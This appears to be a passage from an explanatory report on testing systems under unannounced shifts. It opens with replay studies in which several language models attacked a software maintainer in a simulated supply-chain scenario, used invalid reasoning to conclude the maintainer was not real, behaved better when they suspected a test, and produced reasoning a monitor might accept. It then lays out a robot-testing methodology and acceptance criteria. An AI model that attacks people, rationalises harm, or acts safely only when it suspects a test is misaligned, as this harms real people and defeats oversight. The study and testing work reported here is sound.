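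The models' written reasoning supports this qualification. In replays where they attacked, the models considered possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 discussed whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have sometimes favored the opposite conclusion.

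An explicit prohibition helped much more than facts about the target. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Such a prohibition would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary. Writing one also requires knowing about the danger beforehand, which is rarely possible with an unannounced shift.

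### Newer models and outside limits

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays on seven models. Six of them often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. These six were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not for the other three.

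The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and models that suspect a test generally don't attack. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's conduct severe (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026). Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement in newer models (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). If awareness explains much of it, Opus 5.5 may behave worse in a real task that does not look like a test.

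Newer models do not always behave more safely, even in tests. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards turned off, took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The October replays did not include Astra because it too often recognized that they were simulated.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the same bad arguments as the model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

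Limits outside the model do not depend on its reasoning. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. The robot operator could likewise keep the password for the live fleet out of the practice system, so a person has to grant access before the agent can move a real robot.

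## Testing a system with hidden shifts

Before the delivery robot goes onto public roads, its operator can change the test conditions without warning and see whether the detector, the caution rule and the staff on call handle the changes. This takes one team to run the robot and another to control the conditions and keep the schedule secret until all the results are in.

### Running the trials

1. List the kinds of shift to test. For the robot, these could be a sudden loss of grip, tire wear, frost that comes and goes, faster traffic and a dirty range sensor.
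2. Check that a policy designed for each new regime can deliver parcels there within the safety limit.
3. Set the size of each shift by its effect on a robot that does not respond to it. One version might double the rate of unsafe crossings, and another might raise it tenfold.
4. Draw the switch times at random and lock the schedule away.
5. Start each trial with a fresh copy of the software. Let the robot make at least 5,000 crossings in familiar conditions, introduce the shift, and record at least 20,000 more. Add some longer runs with several switches, so that old regimes return.
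6. Repeat each trial with the same traffic and weather but no shift.
7. Repeat it once more with the shift announced.

The second step prevents a misleading failure. If the road is so icy that the robot is safe only at the curb, the trial cannot show whether it adapts. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh and Shrivastava (2026) test language-model agents by changing their computer environment so that a strategy that used to work now fails, and they confirm that the task is still solvable.

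For the third step, testers can follow the example of Nasvytis and colleagues, who chose three noise levels that lowered an agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. Gradual shifts also need to vary in duration, for example from 10 to 300 days.

If switches came at fixed intervals in the longer runs, a learning system could anticipate them. A minimum gap followed by a random wait prevents this. The minimum has to give the robot enough time to recover, which it didn't have in the adjustment-speed test because new switches kept interrupting the recovery. The robot's test for lifting restrictions takes about 9,700 crossings on average, so 20,000 crossings is a reasonable minimum.

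The operators can also pick up clues, such as a gap in the log or a crew arriving at the track. The crew should therefore also visit during trials without a shift, but change nothing. If the trials run in random order, the operators never know whether a shift is coming.

Trials without a shift should still include brief disturbances, such as a skid on wet leaves or one reckless driver, to test whether the system can tell them from lasting shifts. A robot that stays in its fallback for a week after one skid is too cautious. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests a similar ability in language-model agents, which have to distinguish temporary tool failures from lasting changes.

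Comparing a system's performance with and without notice of a shift shows how much harm the lack of notice causes. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a simulation toolkit that lets the experimenter choose whether to tell the agent about a change. In one test, a planning method balancing a pole whose mass kept changing earned an average reward of 703 with notice and 149 without. But notice does not always help. Another method, AlphaZero, earned 204 with notice and 251 without.

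### What to record

For every crossing, the log should record the true regime, the number of crossings since the last switch, whether the crossing was unsafe, and any alarm, fallback or request for help.

The detection delay starts at the physical change, so it includes the time needed to collect the data, which Almansour and Tonguz left out of their timings. For a gradual shift, it also helps to measure the delay from when the risk passes the limit. If tire wear steadily raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% over 300 days, the risk passes the 0.2% limit after about 33 days, so an alarm on day 25 is early but not false.

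A test report should give the whole distribution of delays and count missed shifts separately. Nasvytis and colleagues recorded each missed shift as a delay equal to the full length of the episode. With episodes of 200 steps, an average delay of 100 could mean that the detector always took 100 steps, or that it caught half the shifts immediately and missed the rest.

Violations need to be lined up by the time since the switch. At d crossings after a switch, the violation rate is

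h(d) = unsafe crossings at position d / switches followed for at least d crossings.

Because unsafe crossings are rare, a plot of h(d) is spiky, as Tomashevskiy found with simulated cars. Grouping the crossings into blocks of 2,000 makes it readable. The worst burst is the highest rate in any W consecutive crossings,

max over t of (vₜ₋W₊₁ + … + vₜ) / W,

where v is 1 for an unsafe crossing and 0 for a safe one.

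Time in fallback and the number of parcels delivered show how much work the robot gives up for safety. Measuring the load on human helpers requires a simulated fleet in which all the robots meet the same shift at once, since a single robot would never overload them.

Finally, the team measures forgetting when an old regime returns, as Coursey and colleagues did, but uses the rate of unsafe crossings instead of reward.

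### How an average hides a burst

The following figures are invented. They count unsafe crossings during 300 days with five switches, 60 days apart, at 1,000 crossings a day.

| Switch | Days 1–2 | Days 3–10 | Days 11–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road surface | 19 | 14 | 47 |
| Frost | 22 | 11 | 52 |
| Thaw | 3 | 8 | 49 |
| Faster traffic | 17 | 12 | 51 |
| Frost again | 21 | 9 | 46 |
| Total | 82 | 54 | 245 |
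| Share of crossings | 0.82% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

The robot made 381 unsafe crossings out of 300,000, or 0.13%, which is within the limit of 0.2%. But in the first two days after a switch, the rate was 0.82%, about eight times the normal rate. That figure includes the thaw, which was harmless and lowers the average. After the other four switches, the early rate was 0.99%.

The two frost rows also show that the robot kept little or nothing of what it learned during the first frost. Its rate was down to about 0.10% by the end of that frost, but when frost returned, the robot made almost as many unsafe crossings in two days as it had the first time.

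*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a published test of eight language models, shows a similar contrast. The models were given cases described by several numbers and had to work out a hidden rule that determined the best of four actions. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. The change lowered the average score by 6.2 percentage points compared with matched runs in which the rule stayed the same. But the six models that had learned something about the rule lost an average of 26.9 points right after the change, and they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level at the end of the runs.

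### How many trials are enough

If a detector misses a share p of shifts, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

A detector that misses at least 1% of shifts would pass all 299 trials less than 5% of the time. If the detector passes all 299, the team can state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such shifts. 298 trials would not be quite enough, because a detector that misses 1% of shifts would pass them all just over 5% of the time.

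A plan that tolerates one miss needs 473 trials. The team has to choose between the plans before testing, because adding trials after each miss makes it easier for a bad detector to pass. The plan that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 0.5% of shifts passes only 22% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% passes 74% of the time.

A test needs a deadline for counting a shift as missed, since almost any detector will raise an alarm eventually. A deadline based on harm works for both sudden and gradual shifts. Suppose a shift counts as missed if the robot has raised no alarm by the time the shift has added 18 expected unsafe crossings. The robot then has two days to raise an alarm after a sudden tenfold rise in risk, and about 35 days from the start of the 300-day tire wear.

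The robot's CUSUM for unsafe crossings would almost certainly fail. It takes about 980 crossings on average to detect the new road surface, but about one time in 20 it takes more than 2,000, so the team should expect about 15 missed detections in 299 trials. It would do even worse on tire wear, where it doesn't start to climb steadily until around day 97. Counting near misses would probably be fast enough on the new surface if near misses also become ten times as common.

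The trials must also be independent, so each one starts with a fresh copy of the robot. If one learning robot went through 299 shifts in a row, its experience of the early ones would affect how it handled the later ones.

### What a pass covers

The 1% figure applies only to the kinds, sizes and proportions of shifts tested. Suppose the detector misses 4% of tire-wear shifts and nothing else. If tire wear makes up a fifth of the trials, the overall miss rate is 0.8%, so the claim of "fewer than 1%" is true but misleading. Making a separate claim for each of the robot's five kinds of shift requires 299 trials of each, or 1,495 trials. With 60 trials of each, no misses would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 5% of each kind.

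Performance on one kind of shift can be a poor guide to performance on another. PEDM, the detector that did so poorly on correlated noise, separated abnormal steps from normal ones perfectly when Nasvytis and colleagues added a large constant error to the actions of a pole-balancing agent. In 17.7% of episodes, the models that Wang and colleagues tested recognized that one factor in the rule had replaced another but missed that a third had reversed its effect. They recognized the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4.1%.

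No number of trials can cover a kind of shift that nobody thought to include. After deployment, the operator should add every new kind of incident to the test and run it again.

The 1,495 trials, at 25,000 crossings each, require more than 37 million crossings. One robot would need about a century to complete them, so most of the trials have to take place in simulation. The result depends on how well the simulator reproduces grip, sensors and drivers, which a smaller test on a closed track with foam cars can check. If the robot detects all of 59 hidden shifts there, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of shifts of that kind.

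The matched trials without a shift provide another 37 million crossings for counting false alarms. If the average run length were one million crossings, the team would expect about 37 false alarms and would be unlikely to see 25 or fewer. A count that low is therefore good evidence that the average run length is longer than one million crossings.

### Published benchmarks

None of these three published tests combines hidden boundaries, gradual changes and a safety score.

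| Benchmark | Are boundaries hidden? | Are changes gradual? | Is safety scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged robots and robot arm, Coursey and colleagues | No | No | Yes, as total cost |
| NS-Gym, Keplinger and colleagues | If the user chooses | They can be | No, only reward |
| AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only the quality of choices |

The first test supplies boundaries, and Meinert and colleagues note that Continual World and COOM, two other test suites for continual reinforcement learning, do too. The first test's total cost can hide a burst of violations, just as an average can, so a new test should also record when each violation occurs.

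NS-Gym may be the easiest to extend. It can already hide changes and make them gradual, and it works with the same family of robot simulators that Coursey and colleagues used. A researcher could add the speed limits from that study and log violations by time since the change. Any such test should also include matched runs without a change, as AdaExploreBench does.

### Acceptance table for the delivery robot

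The thresholds below are examples. The operator has to set them before the first trial, and a robot that works near a school would need stricter ones.

| Measure | Trials | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Missed shifts | 299 hidden shifts of each of the five kinds | The alarm comes before 18 expected extra unsafe crossings, every time |
| Detection delay | Sudden tenfold rises in risk | 95% of delays are under 500 crossings |
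| False alarms | 37 million crossings without a shift | There are at most 25 |
| Needless caution | The same crossings | It spends under 1% of its time in fallback and delivers at least 98% as many parcels as a robot without the safeguards |
| Early violations | First 2,000 crossings after each switch | At most 0.4% are unsafe, on average, for each kind and size of shift |
| Worst burst | Any 1,000 consecutive crossings | At most 10 are unsafe, in at least 99% of trials |
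| Recovery | Crossings 18,001 to 20,000 after each switch | At most 0.2% are unsafe, and the robot is back in normal operation in at least 90% of trials |
| Return of an old regime | 50 long runs in which frost returns | The early rate of unsafe crossings is at most 0.1 percentage points above the rate at the end of the previous frost |
| Load on human helpers | 100 simulated robots meeting the same shift at once | No request waits longer than a minute, and no robot waits in a lane |
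| Check of the simulator | 59 hidden shifts on a closed track | The alarm meets the same deadline every time |
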